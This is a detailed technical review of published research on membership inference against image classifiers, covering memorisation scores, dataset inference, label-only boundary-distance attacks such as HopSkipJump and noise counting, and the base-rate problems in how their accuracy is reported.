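Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much a model's ability to classify an image depends on having trained on that image. They define an image's memorisation as the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability when the image is left out of training. To estimate this for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained 2,000 models on random subsets containing 70% of the training images. For each image, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not.

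About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Such an image lies on the wrong side of the boundary in at least 30% of the models that did not train on it. The gap attack's accuracy on a single image is one half plus half the image's memorisation score, so it would be right at least 65% of the time on each of these images. The most memorised images were atypical, outlying or mislabelled. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, where the images vary less and each class has many examples.

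Feldman and Zhang also searched for memorised training images whose presence raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. In ImageNet, 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set) depended on a training image in this way, and 1,298 of those depended on only one. These test images have so little support in the training set that whether the model classifies them correctly can depend on a single similar photograph.

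*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) connects difficulty to distance more directly, using a different measure called prediction depth. At successive layers of a network, each image's 30 nearest training images vote on its class. The prediction depth is the layer from which this vote always agrees with the network's final answer. It is small for typical images and large for confusing or mislabelled ones. Images with a small depth had larger logit margins and larger boundary distances on average. The network also learned them earlier in training, and classified them correctly more often when they were not in the training set.

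Baldock and colleagues measured prediction depth separately for images in the training set and images held out of it, because the same image can be easy in one set and hard in the other. Images that are easy only when the model has trained on them should be the best targets for a distance attack.

Mickisch and colleagues also found that misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. They suggest that training pulls the boundary towards misclassified images to correct them. An image that has just become correctly classified is then still close to the boundary, so members can have small distances too.

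They found no significant difference in distance to the boundary between their training and test images, but this may not contradict the account above. They compared averages over 1,000 images of each kind, and an average can hide a difference that exists only for hard images. They also measured the distance to the closest boundary point that their search could find. Other studies they cite suggest that the boundary is close to an image in a few directions and much farther away in most others. Membership could therefore affect the distance in typical directions without much affecting the shortest distance.

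### A linear model with signal and noise

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, calculate the gap between members and non-members in a simple linear model. Each input has two parts. The first is a signal y·u, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector, so the signal is identical for all examples of a class. The second is D coordinates of Gaussian noise with variance σ², independent of the label. Training starts from zero weights and goes through the n examples once, adding y_i·x_i each time. The final weights are w = Σ y_i·x_i, as in the orthonormal example, although the inputs are no longer orthogonal.

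A fresh example has an average margin of n‖u‖², all of it from the signal, because its noise is as likely to agree with the noise in the weights as to disagree. The weights also contain each member's own noise, whose inner product with itself averages Dσ². So

average member margin − average non-member margin = Dσ².

The difference in margins between members and non-members does not depend on u. With a strong enough signal, the classifier can be right about nearly every member and non-member, which makes the gap attack useless, but the difference in margins remains. Because the model is linear, these statements about margins also hold for distances to the boundary.

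Detecting the gap from one image is difficult because margins vary so much. A fresh example's noise has a random inner product with the noise of each of the n training examples, and the sum has a standard deviation of σ²√(nD). Measured in standard deviations, the gap is √(D/n), which shrinks as the training set grows. Write F(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With the threshold halfway between the two averages,

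balanced accuracy = F(½√(D/n)) and AUC = F(√(D/(2n))).

| Training examples (n), with D = 900 | Gap in standard deviations | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00 | 93.3% | 0.983 |
| 900 | 1.00 | 69.1% | 0.760 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 56.0% | 0.584 |
| 50,000 | 0.13 | 52.7% | 0.538 |

Maini and colleagues mistakenly give the AUC formula as the probability that the attacker guesses correctly. Their example for n = 50,000, a success rate of 52.6%, matches the accuracy formula instead. For the same n, with a threshold strict enough to keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, the attack would find only about 0.16% of members.

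Averaging over many images reduces the noise but not the gap. Suppose someone compares the average margin of k suspected members with that of k fresh images. The difference has a standard deviation of σ²√(2nD/k), so a test with its threshold at half the gap wrongly accuses an innocent model with probability

1 − F(½√(kD/(2n))).

Maini and colleagues assume in their theorem that the test uses all n training examples. The n then cancels out, so with D = 900 the error is about 10^−26 for any training set size. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that the result is much weaker with fewer images. For n = 50,000 and D = 900, their formula gives an error of 44% with 10 images and 37% with 50. Reducing it to 1% takes about 2,400 images.

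Szyller and colleagues also argue that D cannot be large in a useful classifier, because the noise would drown out the signal. In the cases they analyse, accuracy on new examples is at most F(10/√D), which is 99.9% for D = 10 but only 62% for D = 1,000. With D = 10, a test of a model on 10,000 images would still have a false positive rate of 31%. The argument against a large D applies only to weak signals, since a longer u would raise the accuracy without changing the gap.

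### Testing a whole training set at once

Maini and colleagues built on this idea with dataset inference, a method for owners who suspect that a rival has stolen their model or its training data. The owner checks whether the rival's model behaves on the owner's private images as it would on members. For each image, the label-only version of the test steps in a random direction until the predicted label changes, and records the distance. It does this 30 times per image, with three kinds of random noise. A small network, trained on such distances from the owner's model, turns the 30 numbers into a score. A t-test then compares the scores of private and public images on the suspect model.

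The table shows results with 10 private images. The effect size is the difference between the average scores of the two groups, and a small p-value counts as evidence of theft.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10: effect size (p-value) | CIFAR-100: effect size (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own model | 1.82 (10^−42) | 1.97 (10^−44) |
| Different architecture, same training data | 1.40 (10^−10) | 1.47 (10^−14) |
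| Copy trained on labels from the owner's model | 1.01 (10^−4) | 0.11 (10^−1) |
| Independent model | −0.40 (0.68) | −1.79 (1) |

Each p-value is a harmonic mean over 100 repetitions, and the smallest values dominate that mean, so the exponents are only a rough guide. Still, 10 images were often enough in practice, whereas the linear model predicts that thousands would be needed. Either membership affects distance much more in deep networks, or the private and public images differed in some other way.

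Random directions also worked better than a white-box search for the closest boundary point in most of the experiments. On the owner's own CIFAR-10 model, the white-box search only reached a p-value of 10^−4. Maini and colleagues suggest that the gradient search is numerically unstable, and that it measures the worst-case distance, whereas random steps measure a typical one. The second explanation would help reconcile their results with those of Mickisch and colleagues, who looked only for the closest boundary point.

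### False accusations

Szyller and colleagues noticed that the independent model in these experiments was a poor control. It was trained on the same public set that supplied the scoring network's examples of non-members. The public images in the final comparison were therefore members for this model. Any membership signal would push the model's effect size below zero and make a false accusation less likely, which fits the negative values in the table.

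In a fairer test, Szyller and colleagues split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at random into two halves. They trained the owner's model on one half and an independent model on the other, and used the official test set as the public images. They did the same for CIFAR-100 and ran each experiment five times, with 10 private images per test.

| Model | CIFAR-10: effect size (p-value) | CIFAR-100: effect size (p-value) |
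|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 1.62 (10^−18) | 1.80 (10^−30) |
| Innocent model, trained on the other half | 1.14 (10^−8) | 0.32 (10^−2) |
| Model trained on the public images | −0.29 (0.46) | −0.37 (0.67) |

The test gave a false positive for the innocent model on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the effect size for the innocent model was 70% of that for the owner's model, although the innocent model had trained on neither the private nor the public images. Revealing more private images increased the test's confidence in the false positive. Training the scoring network on more data or making it larger did not help.

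They argue that models trained on samples from the same population have similar margins, and they support this with a theorem that bounds the expected difference. This could explain why the innocent model resembles the owner's model, but not why it separates private images from public ones. If both groups were random draws from one population, and the scoring network had not used those images before, a model trained on neither group should treat them alike on average. The t-test would then raise false alarms only at its nominal rate. So the private and public images may have differed in difficulty or in some other respect, or the scoring network may have overfitted to them. The experiments do not show which. In either case, a difference in distance between CIFAR-10's official training and test images does not by itself measure membership.

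The test can also miss real theft. Szyller and colleagues applied adversarial training to a model that used the owner's full CIFAR-10 training set. The effect size fell from 1.59 to 0.12, with a p-value of 0.15, so the test no longer flagged the model. Adversarial training also reduced the model's accuracy from 92% to 86%, and from 73% to 60% in the same experiment on CIFAR-100.

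## Experiments that measure distance from predicted labels alone

Early membership attacks relied on a model's confidences, so attackers seemed limited to the gap attack when a model returned only labels. In 2020, two groups independently showed that an attacker can estimate boundary distance from labels and use it to infer membership. Choquette-Choo and colleagues published their work at a machine learning conference in 2021, and Zheng Li and Yang Zhang published *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* at a computer security conference that November.

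The first study assumes an attacker who knows the target model's architecture and training procedure, has other images from the same population, and can train a reference model. Li and Zhang's distance attack needs neither extra images nor a reference model.

### How HopSkipJump finds the boundary

A label-only query reveals just one useful fact about an altered image, which is whether it still has its original label. Both groups turned these answers into a distance with HopSkipJump, an algorithm that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) to find small changes that fool a classifier. It works as follows:

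1. Start from an image with a different label, for example by mixing random noise into the original until the label changes.
2. Search the straight line between this image and the original by repeatedly halving the interval in which the label changes. This gives a point almost exactly on the boundary.
3. Make many tiny random changes to that point and query each result. Average the changes, counting those that give the new label as positive and those that give the original label as negative. The average points roughly straight across the boundary.
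4. Take a step in that direction, into the region with the new label. If the step lands back in the original region, halve it until it doesn't.
5. Return to step 2 from the new point.

The linear classifier from the first section, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, shows why this reduces the distance. The point (1, 1) lies 0.4 from the boundary. A search that starts from (1, −1) first meets the boundary at (1, 0.5), which is 0.5 from (1, 1). If the direction estimates are exact, the next two rounds find boundary points at distances of 0.42 and 0.41.

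In a deep network, the boundary is curved, and the search can settle on a point that isn't the closest. Chen and colleagues prove only that, even with exact gradients, the search converges to a stationary point, where small movements along the boundary no longer shorten the distance to first order. Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, tested the usual search on 200 correctly classified images. It came within 10% of the shortest distance found by any method for only 107 of them. The outcome depended heavily on which class the search ended in. A version that started from each of the other classes, and gradually dropped the least promising ones, came within 10% for 199 of the images.

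These errors had little effect on membership inference. Among correctly classified images, the improved search raised the attack's AUC from 0.629 to 0.638 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.672 to 0.681 on CIFAR-100. Most of the overlap between members and non-members must therefore have another cause.

The distance also depends on how many queries the attacker can make. The table shows median L2 distances that Chen and colleagues measured on correctly classified test images, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

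| Images and network | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20-layer ResNet | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100, 20-layer ResNet | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet, 50-layer ResNet | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On ImageNet, the search had not converged after 25,000 queries. An attacker must therefore use the same number of queries for every image, and for any reference model. Otherwise an image could appear to be a member only because its search stopped early.

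### Counting label changes under noise

Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They added Gaussian noise to an image many times and counted how often the model still gave the correct label. An image far from the boundary should keep its label more often than one near it.

For a linear classifier, this count determines the distance exactly, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel. Only its component at right angles to the boundary can change the label, and this component is also normal with standard deviation σ. If μ is the share of noisy copies with a changed label, then

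distance = −σ·F⁻¹(μ),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability function F from the previous section. In their example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies a distance of 0.23. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, a typical noisy copy lies about 5.5 from the original, more than 20 times as far away as the boundary. Its label still rarely changes, because almost all of the movement is parallel to the boundary.

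The choice of σ determines which distances the attacker can tell apart. The formula gives these results for σ = 0.1:

| Distance from the boundary | Copies that change label | Expected number among 300 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30.9% | 93 |
| 0.10 | 15.9% | 48 |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | 7 |
| 0.40 | 0.003% | 0.01 |

With 300 copies, an attacker could estimate a distance of 0.10 to within about 9%, but could not distinguish 0.40 from any larger distance. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore chose σ by testing different values on the reference model.

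Deep networks follow the linear formula fairly well. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which 1% of an image's noisy copies were misclassified, and compared it with the distance to the boundary found by a white-box search. Most test images lay close to the linear prediction. The largest departures came from an adversarially trained model, whose distances were greater than predicted. These results support using noise to measure distance, but they don't show that distance reveals membership, because all the images were test images.

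### Choosing a threshold

Choquette-Choo and colleagues set their threshold on a reference model in the usual way and used the same threshold for all images. Training more reference models did not significantly change the accuracy of their attacks.

Li and Zhang replaced the reference model with random images. They drew every pixel from a uniform distribution, so the images were almost certainly not in the training set. They measured each image's distance to the target model's decision boundary and used a percentile of these distances as the threshold. In tests with 100 random images, any percentile from the 30th to the 80th gave similarly good results.

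That is a wide range, but they tested the method only on the most overfitted model for each dataset. When members and non-members have very different distances, almost any threshold between them will work. On a model where the two groups overlap more, the choice of percentile would matter more, and the attacker would have no known members to check it against. Random pixels also don't resemble photographs, so their distances may not match those of unseen photographs.

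### Distance compared with confidence

Choquette-Choo and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much accuracy an attacker loses by seeing only predicted labels. They trained one model on 30,000 CIFAR-100 images and another on 1,000 MNIST digits, then tested each attack on equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 accuracy | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | 83.5% | 53.2% |
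| Labels of shifted or rotated copies | 84.6% | 53.9% |
| Boundary distance | 88.0% | 57.8% |
| Full list of confidences | 88.1% | 55.7% |
| Boundary distance combined with shifted copies | 89.2% | 58.7% |

On CIFAR-100, boundary distance was practically as accurate as the confidences, and on MNIST it was 2.1 percentage points more accurate. The combined attack, which also measures the boundary distance of slightly shifted copies of the image, was the most accurate on both datasets.

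Confidences contain at least as much information as labels, because the predicted label is the class with the highest confidence. An attacker who sees the confidences can therefore carry out any label-only attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues did not test a confidence attack that also used shifted copies, but they expected it to do about as well as their combined attack.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the target model trained on 30,000 images, half of the collection, and the reference model trained on the other half. Each model's members therefore served as the other's non-members. A real attacker would rarely have both groups. This unusual design probably had little effect on the distance attack, since a single threshold cannot store information about individual images.

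They tested the noise method on records other than images, with 10,000 noisy copies per record. On shopping records, it was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the attack that uses confidences and 67.1% for the gap attack. On census records, it was right 58.7% of the time, the same as the gap attack, while the attack that uses confidences reached 59.9%. The improvement over the gap attack from counting label changes therefore depends on the data and the model.

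They also looked at outliers, which they defined as images with few close neighbours in the reference model's second-last layer. Restricting the attack to about 2% of images chosen this way always made its positive findings more reliable. This fits the earlier argument that training on an image changes its distance most when few other training images resemble it.

### The number of queries

Choquette-Choo and colleagues varied the number of queries per image for a model trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. About 2,500 queries per image were enough for HopSkipJump to match both the confidence attack and a white-box attack that used the model's weights to search for the boundary. One commercial service would charge about $0.25 per image for that many queries. With about 12,500 queries, enough for five full searches, the combined attack did better than all the others. Below 300 queries, the noise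 method was the most accurate of their label-only attacks.

Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump's distance estimates on CIFAR-10 kept falling well after 2,500 queries. The membership attack can succeed anyway because it only needs the estimates for members to stay larger than those for non-members.

Li and Zhang found a similar plateau, with the AUC rising sharply at first and stabilising after about 2,500 queries. They conclude that limiting queries would not be a good defence, because 131 queries already gave an AUC of 0.823 on CIFAR-10 and 0.927 on CIFAR-100. But the gap attack, which needs only one query, had an AUC of 0.815 on the same CIFAR-10 model, so the first 130 extra queries added less than 0.01.

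Thousands of similar queries may also reveal the attack. Jebreel and colleagues classify an attack's query count as high if it exceeds 500 per image, partly because more queries make detection more likely.

### Distances on very small training sets

Li and Zhang used four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs in 43 classes, and photographs of 19 people's faces. For each dataset, they trained six models on progressively smaller training sets to increase overfitting. The CIFAR-10 training sets ranged from 3,000 images to 100, and the face training sets from 350 to 100.

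Their largest reported contrast comes from the CIFAR-10 model with 100 training images. Measured with HopSkipJump, the average distance to the boundary was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members, almost a tenfold difference. Some of this difference probably reflects accuracy alone, because their algorithm gives a misclassified image a distance of zero. The gap attack's AUC of 0.815 means that the model's train and test accuracy differed by 63 percentage points. If the model classified every member correctly, it classified only 37% of non-members correctly, and their average distance would have to be about 0.30 to bring the average for all non-members to 0.11. Among correctly classified images, members would then still lie about 3.6 times as far from the boundary as non-members.

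The choice of norm made little difference, except for L0, which counts how many pixel values changed. On the CIFAR-10 model with 2,000 training images, the AUC was 0.897 for L1 (the sum of all pixel changes), 0.896 for L2 and 0.903 for L∞ (the largest change to any pixel), but 0.741 for L0. HopSkipJump minimised L2 distance here, which usually means changing many pixels slightly, so L0 is probably a poor measure of distance to the boundary.

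Li and Zhang give exact AUCs for several attacks on two of the models. One of these, the transfer attack, uses loss rather than distance. The attacker labels other images with the target's predictions, trains a copy of the target on them, and treats an image's low loss on the copy as a sign that the image was in the target's training set.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,500 training images | Faces, 250 training images |
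|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | 0.705 | 0.665 |
| Transfer attack | 0.750 | 0.666 |
| Confidence attack | 0.866 | 0.755 |
| Boundary distance | 0.875 | 0.862 |

Boundary distance has the highest AUC on both models, but the comparison probably understates how well an attacker could do with confidences. The confidence attack learned to recognise members from a reference model trained on half of the attacker's images. For CIFAR-10, that was 23,000 images, about 15 times as many as the target had. A model with that much more data would normally overfit less, so its confidences on members would differ from the target's. The distance attack had no such mismatch, since AUC doesn't require a threshold.

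### Certified radii

HopSkipJump can overestimate the distance, so Li and Zhang also calculated a certified radius, which is meant to be a lower bound. The method classifies many noisy copies of an image. Let p₁ be the share of copies that get the true label, and p₂ the largest share that get any one other label. If p₁ is larger than p₂, then

certified radius = (σ/2) × (F⁻¹(p₁) − F⁻¹(p₂)).

With two classes, p₂ equals 1 − p₁, and the certified radius becomes σ·F⁻¹(p₁). This is the distance formula of Ford and colleagues, so the certified radius is closely related to the noise attack. If the classifier is also linear, the radius equals the true boundary distance.

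For a deep network, the guarantee applies to a smoothed classifier, which gives each image the most common label among its noisy copies. It does not strictly apply to the original model, although Li and Zhang treat it as a lower bound for that model too. The table shows the average radii for the largest and smallest training sets in each collection.

| Images | Training set size | Members | Non-members |
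|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 0.1392 | 0.1201 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.1814 | 0.0909 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7,000 | 0.0068 | 0.0033 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 0.0157 | 0.0080 |
| Traffic signs | 600 | 0.0300 | 0.0210 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 0.0464 | 0.0385 |
| Faces | 350 | 0.0571 | 0.0607 |
| Faces | 100 | 0.1242 | 0.1110 |

Members had the larger average radius in 23 of the 24 models. The exception was the face model with 350 training images, where the average radius was 0.0571 for members and 0.0607 for non-members. That model had the largest training set of the face models, so it should have been the least overfitted. The difference could also easily be due to chance, because it is small and only 100 non-members were available.

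Li and Zhang say that the difference in average radius between members and non-members generally increases with overfitting. Their figures support this only loosely. From the largest training set to the smallest, the difference grew nearly fivefold on CIFAR-10 but shrank slightly for traffic signs. For the CIFAR-10 model with 500 training images, the two averages were almost identical, at 0.1036 and 0.1032. An image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong has no positive radius, so these averages partly reflect the model's accuracy.

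### Overfitted models and average scores

Choquette-Choo and colleagues say they aimed to show that labels are sufficient in settings where membership inference was already known to work. Their experiments are good evidence that hiding a model's confidences does not stop an attacker who would have succeeded with them. The researchers do not show that label-only attacks work on models people would use, and they leave larger training sets to later research.

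The CIFAR-100 model had an accuracy gap of 67 percentage points, so its test accuracy was at most 33%. The gap was far above Jebreel and colleagues' limit of ten. A model trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, as in the query experiment, classified 49.7% of test images correctly. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also attacked a stronger network, trained with a method that can reach 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Attacks using distance again did about as well as those using confidence, but this network was also trained on only a subset of the images. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with 100 to 10,000 training images, every attack became less accurate as the training set grew.

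Average accuracy also hides many false alarms. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacks found nearly all members. If the CIFAR-100 distance attack found every member, its accuracy of 88.0% implies that it also flagged 24% of non-members. The consequences depend on how common members are among the images tested. If a share p of them are members, the share of flagged images that really are members is

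precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

The attack's precision is 81% when half of the images are members, as in the experiment, but only 32% when one in ten is. Jebreel and colleagues use one in ten as their realistic case and require a precision of at least 95%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues defend using equal numbers of members and non-members with the example of an attacker who knows that a patient took part in one of two medical studies, but not which one.

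Raising the threshold may not reduce the false alarms, because Xu's experiments suggest that the images farthest from the boundary are not mostly members. Xu ran the HopSkipJump attack on models with training sets of up to 50,000 images, first on random members and non-members and then only on images that the model classified correctly. In the second test, the gap attack does no better than chance, so any success above chance comes from distance.

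| Training images | Accuracy gap | AUC, all images | AUC, correctly classified | TPR at 1% FPR, all images | TPR at 1% FPR, correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 18 points | 0.698 | 0.629 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 28 points | 0.822 | 0.727 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 50,000 | 34 points | 0.784 | 0.672 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 30,000 | 42 points | 0.832 | 0.719 | 1.6% | 0.2% |

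Distance carries information about membership beyond whether the model is right, since the AUC stays well above 0.5 for correctly classified images. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found at most 1% of members on three of the four models, which is no better than random guessing. Each test had only about 500 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 1% means about five images, and the exact percentages are uncertain.

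In *OSLO*, Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) found much the same on 18-layer residual networks trained on 25,000 images. On CIFAR-100, no label-only attack from the two original studies identified more than 2.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. On CIFAR-10, they chose each attack's threshold to maximize precision while still identifying more than 1% of members. Precision was 64.5% for HopSkipJump and 61.3% for Gaussian noise, compared with 50% for guessing.

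Peng and colleagues attribute this to using one threshold for every image. When they raised the HopSkipJump threshold until it flagged only 4.4% of the CIFAR-10 images as members, 39% of the flagged images were still non-members. Non-members that are easy to classify pass any such threshold, so newer label-only attacks use a separate standard for each image.

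## Experiments in which distance did not separate members from non-members

In the studies where distance did separate members from non-members, the researchers mostly trained the target models themselves, often on small training sets. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, mainly tested networks that other people had trained. They found that, among correctly classified images, members and non-members lay at practically the same distance from the decision boundary.

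### Models trained by others

Rezaei and Liu used three existing networks (an AlexNet, a ResNet and a DenseNet) for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two (InceptionV3 and Xception) for ImageNet. They trained only a small MNIST network themselves. Using existing models made comparison with earlier attacks easier and kept their own training choices from biasing the results.

The attacker in these experiments had far more help than a real one would: the weights, unlimited queries and the membership status of up to 80% of the training and test images. It only had to classify the remaining images.

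The researchers estimated each image's distance by moving it in fixed-length steps, each in the direction that most increased the loss, until the predicted label changed. They then searched between the last two points for one where the two classes had almost equal confidence, and recorded its L2 distance from the original image. A logistic regression, fitted to the images with known membership, used this distance to predict whether an image was a member.

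The table gives their results for correctly classified images, where the gap attack does no better than chance. The numbers after ± are standard deviations.

| Images and network | Train / test accuracy | Distance, members | Distance, non-members | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.7% / 99.1% | 1.372 ± 0.40 | 1.371 ± 0.45 | 49.86% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 91.8% / 77.2% | 51.6 ± 15.2 | 50.3 ± 14.7 | 52.36% |
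| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 99.4% / 93.9% | 51.3 ± 15.2 | 50.3 ± 14.7 | 51.05% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 100% / 95.5% | 51.4 ± 15.3 | 50.2 ± 14.6 | 50.14% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 92.5% / 43.9% | 53.6 ± 16.3 | 54.3 ± 15.1 | 50.45% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 95.8% / 74.1% | 52.6 ± 16.4 | 53.3 ± 15.9 | 49.08% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 99.98% / 82.8% | 52.8 ± 16.3 | 53.3 ± 16.0 | 49.74% |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 87.9% / 80.0% | 212.4 ± 64.8 | 218.6 ± 63.0 | 51.75% |
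| ImageNet, Xception | 87.8% / 80.7% | 214.5 ± 64.6 | 216.2 ± 61.9 | 53.01% |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, non-members lay slightly farther from the boundary than members. The logistic regression could learn from the known members whether members lay nearer or farther, so this reversal does not explain why the attack failed on these datasets.

### What a gap of 0.07 standard deviations allows

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the averages differ by 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 15, so the gap is about 0.07 standard deviations. If both groups have normal distributions with the same spread, the best threshold lies halfway between the averages, and

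balanced accuracy = F(gap/2) = F(0.033) = 51.3%,

where F is again the normal probability function. The attack's 51.05% is therefore about as good as these distances allow. Even the largest gap among the CIFAR and ImageNet networks, 0.10 standard deviations for InceptionV3, would give only 51.9%.

In Xu's experiments, described in the previous section, the distance attack had an AUC of 0.629 among correctly classified images against a network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Under the same normal assumption, that AUC corresponds to a gap of 0.47 standard deviations, seven times as large as the gap on the ResNet.

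### Doubts about the distance estimate

Rezaei and Liu acknowledge that their search only approximates the distance to the boundary and that a more accurate method might reveal more about membership. Their figures give stronger reasons to doubt their result.

Misclassified images had almost the same distances as correctly classified ones. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, misclassified members had an average distance of 51.2 and misclassified non-members 50.5. But Mickisch and colleagues found misclassified images much closer to the boundary. The search direction may partly explain this difference. Each step increases the loss for the true class, which pushes a misclassified image even further from that class, and the search stops only when the label changes to another wrong class.

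The average distances also hardly depend on the network. The three CIFAR-10 networks have test accuracies from 77% to 95%, yet their average distances for members are within 0.3 of one another, and their standard deviations are nearly identical. Different networks have different boundaries, so the search may have measured mostly some property of the images, such as their contrast.

The MNIST results look more trustworthy because misclassified digits had an average distance of about 0.01, compared with 1.37 for correctly classified ones. But the MNIST network was almost as accurate on test images as on training images, so there was probably little membership signal.

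Gradients predicted membership better than distance did on one of the same networks, the CIFAR-100 DenseNet. Rezaei and Liu computed the gradients of each image's loss with respect to the weights and to the pixels, and summarised each gradient by seven statistics, including its L1 and L2 norms. On correctly classified images, the attack using weight gradients was right 69.7% of the time and the attack using pixel gradients 70.2%. The distance attack was right 49.7% of the time on that network.

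A loss gradient is small when the model is confident, and the DenseNet's average confidence on correctly classified images was 99.96% for members and 94.67% for non-members. This difference rules out the explanation that the network responded to the two groups alike, but it does not prove that members lay farther from the boundary, because a margin can grow without the distance growing. The DenseNet was an exception, since on the other networks gradients identified membership less than 58% of the time among correctly classified images.

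### Reconciling the null result with the positive studies

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in overfitting. The CIFAR-10 ResNet's train and test accuracies differed by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 67 points for the CIFAR-100 model of Choquette-Choo and colleagues. In a supplementary experiment, Rezaei and Liu trained CIFAR networks from scratch and ran a confidence attack at different epochs. The attack on the CIFAR-10 AlexNet was close to random guessing until about epoch 80, when the test loss stopped improving. Further training helped the attack mainly on misclassified images, and after epoch 160 most of the networks misclassified only a handful of members.

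Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation. The CIFAR-100 AlexNet had an accuracy gap of 48.6 points, yet the distance attack did no better than chance on the images that the network classified correctly. Xu found an AUC of 0.719 for correctly classified images on a CIFAR-100 network with a smaller gap.

The gap attack also accounts for much of the success in the positive studies. Rezaei and Liu removed its contribution by separating correct from incorrect predictions, but Xu also removed it and still found a signal.

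Measurement error is therefore the most likely reason for the remaining disagreement. In *Leveraging Adversarial Examples to Quantify Membership Information Leakage*, Del Grosso, Jalalzai and colleagues (2022) also scored images by the size of the change needed to cause an error, and reported results comparable to or better than the best existing attacks. The null result is good evidence that a crude gradient search does not reveal membership, but much weaker evidence that the true distance to the boundary does not.

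Rezaei and Liu claim more broadly that even their best attacks barely beat the gap attack, but one of their baselines looks wrong. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, they report 66.65% accuracy for the confidence attack and 71.97% for the gap attack. The network's train and test accuracies imply only 58.6% for the gap attack, so the confidence attack probably beat it by about eight points. Their gap attack baselines for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks are within 0.6 points of the values implied by those networks' train and test accuracies.

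### Base rates

Rezaei and Liu's criticism of how researchers report attacks does not depend on the distance estimate. CIFAR has five training images for every test image, and many earlier studies tested attacks at that ratio, so even a poor attack had high precision because most of the images were members.

They demonstrated this with a confidence attack on the CIFAR-100 ResNet that flagged about 88% of members and 64% of non-members. They varied only the mix of members and non-members in the test. The counts below apply these rates to 600 images.

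| Members : non-members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Reported precision | Precision if every image is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 1 | 439 of 500 | 64 of 100 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 : 1 | 262 of 300 | 194 of 300 | 57.7% | 50.0% |
| 1 : 5 | 88 of 100 | 322 of 500 | 21.4% | 16.7% |

The calculation is simpler with odds, meaning the number of members per non-member:

odds after flagging = odds before × TPR/FPR.

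TPR/FPR is about 1.36 for this attack, so a positive finding raises starting odds of membership of 5 to 6.8 (87% precision) and starting odds of 0.2 to 0.27 (21% precision). For the distance attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the ratio is about 1.04, so a positive finding hardly changes the odds.

Jebreel and colleagues require a precision of 95% when one image in ten is a member. Flagging an image must then raise the odds that it is a member from 1/9 to 19, so TPR must be 171 times FPR. An attack that wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand must therefore find 17% of members. One attack they cite tracks an image's loss during training and finds 7.3% of CIFAR-100 members at an FPR of 0.1%. Its precision is 98.65% with equal numbers of members and non-members, but 89.02% when one image in ten is a member.

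Jebreel and colleagues also checked how often published attacks target overfitted models. They could find both train and test accuracy for 37 combinations of attack and dataset, and in 27 of these the two differed by more than ten percentage points.

### Easy images and near-duplicates

A stricter threshold did not help in most of Xu's tests. If distances were normally distributed, an attack with an AUC of 0.629 would find about 3.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, but Xu's attack found 0.8%. For the CIFAR-100 network trained on 30,000 images, the expected rate was 6.6% and the observed rate was 0.2%. The tests were small, but both results suggest that more non-members lie at large distances than a normal distribution predicts.

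Easy non-members are the probable cause. Jebreel and colleagues describe the same source of false alarms in attacks that use loss or confidence.

Other non-members look like members because the training set contains nearly the same photograph. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched CIFAR for test images with near-duplicates in the training set. They used a neural network's internal features to find the training image most similar to each test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 consecutive pairs of clearly different images.

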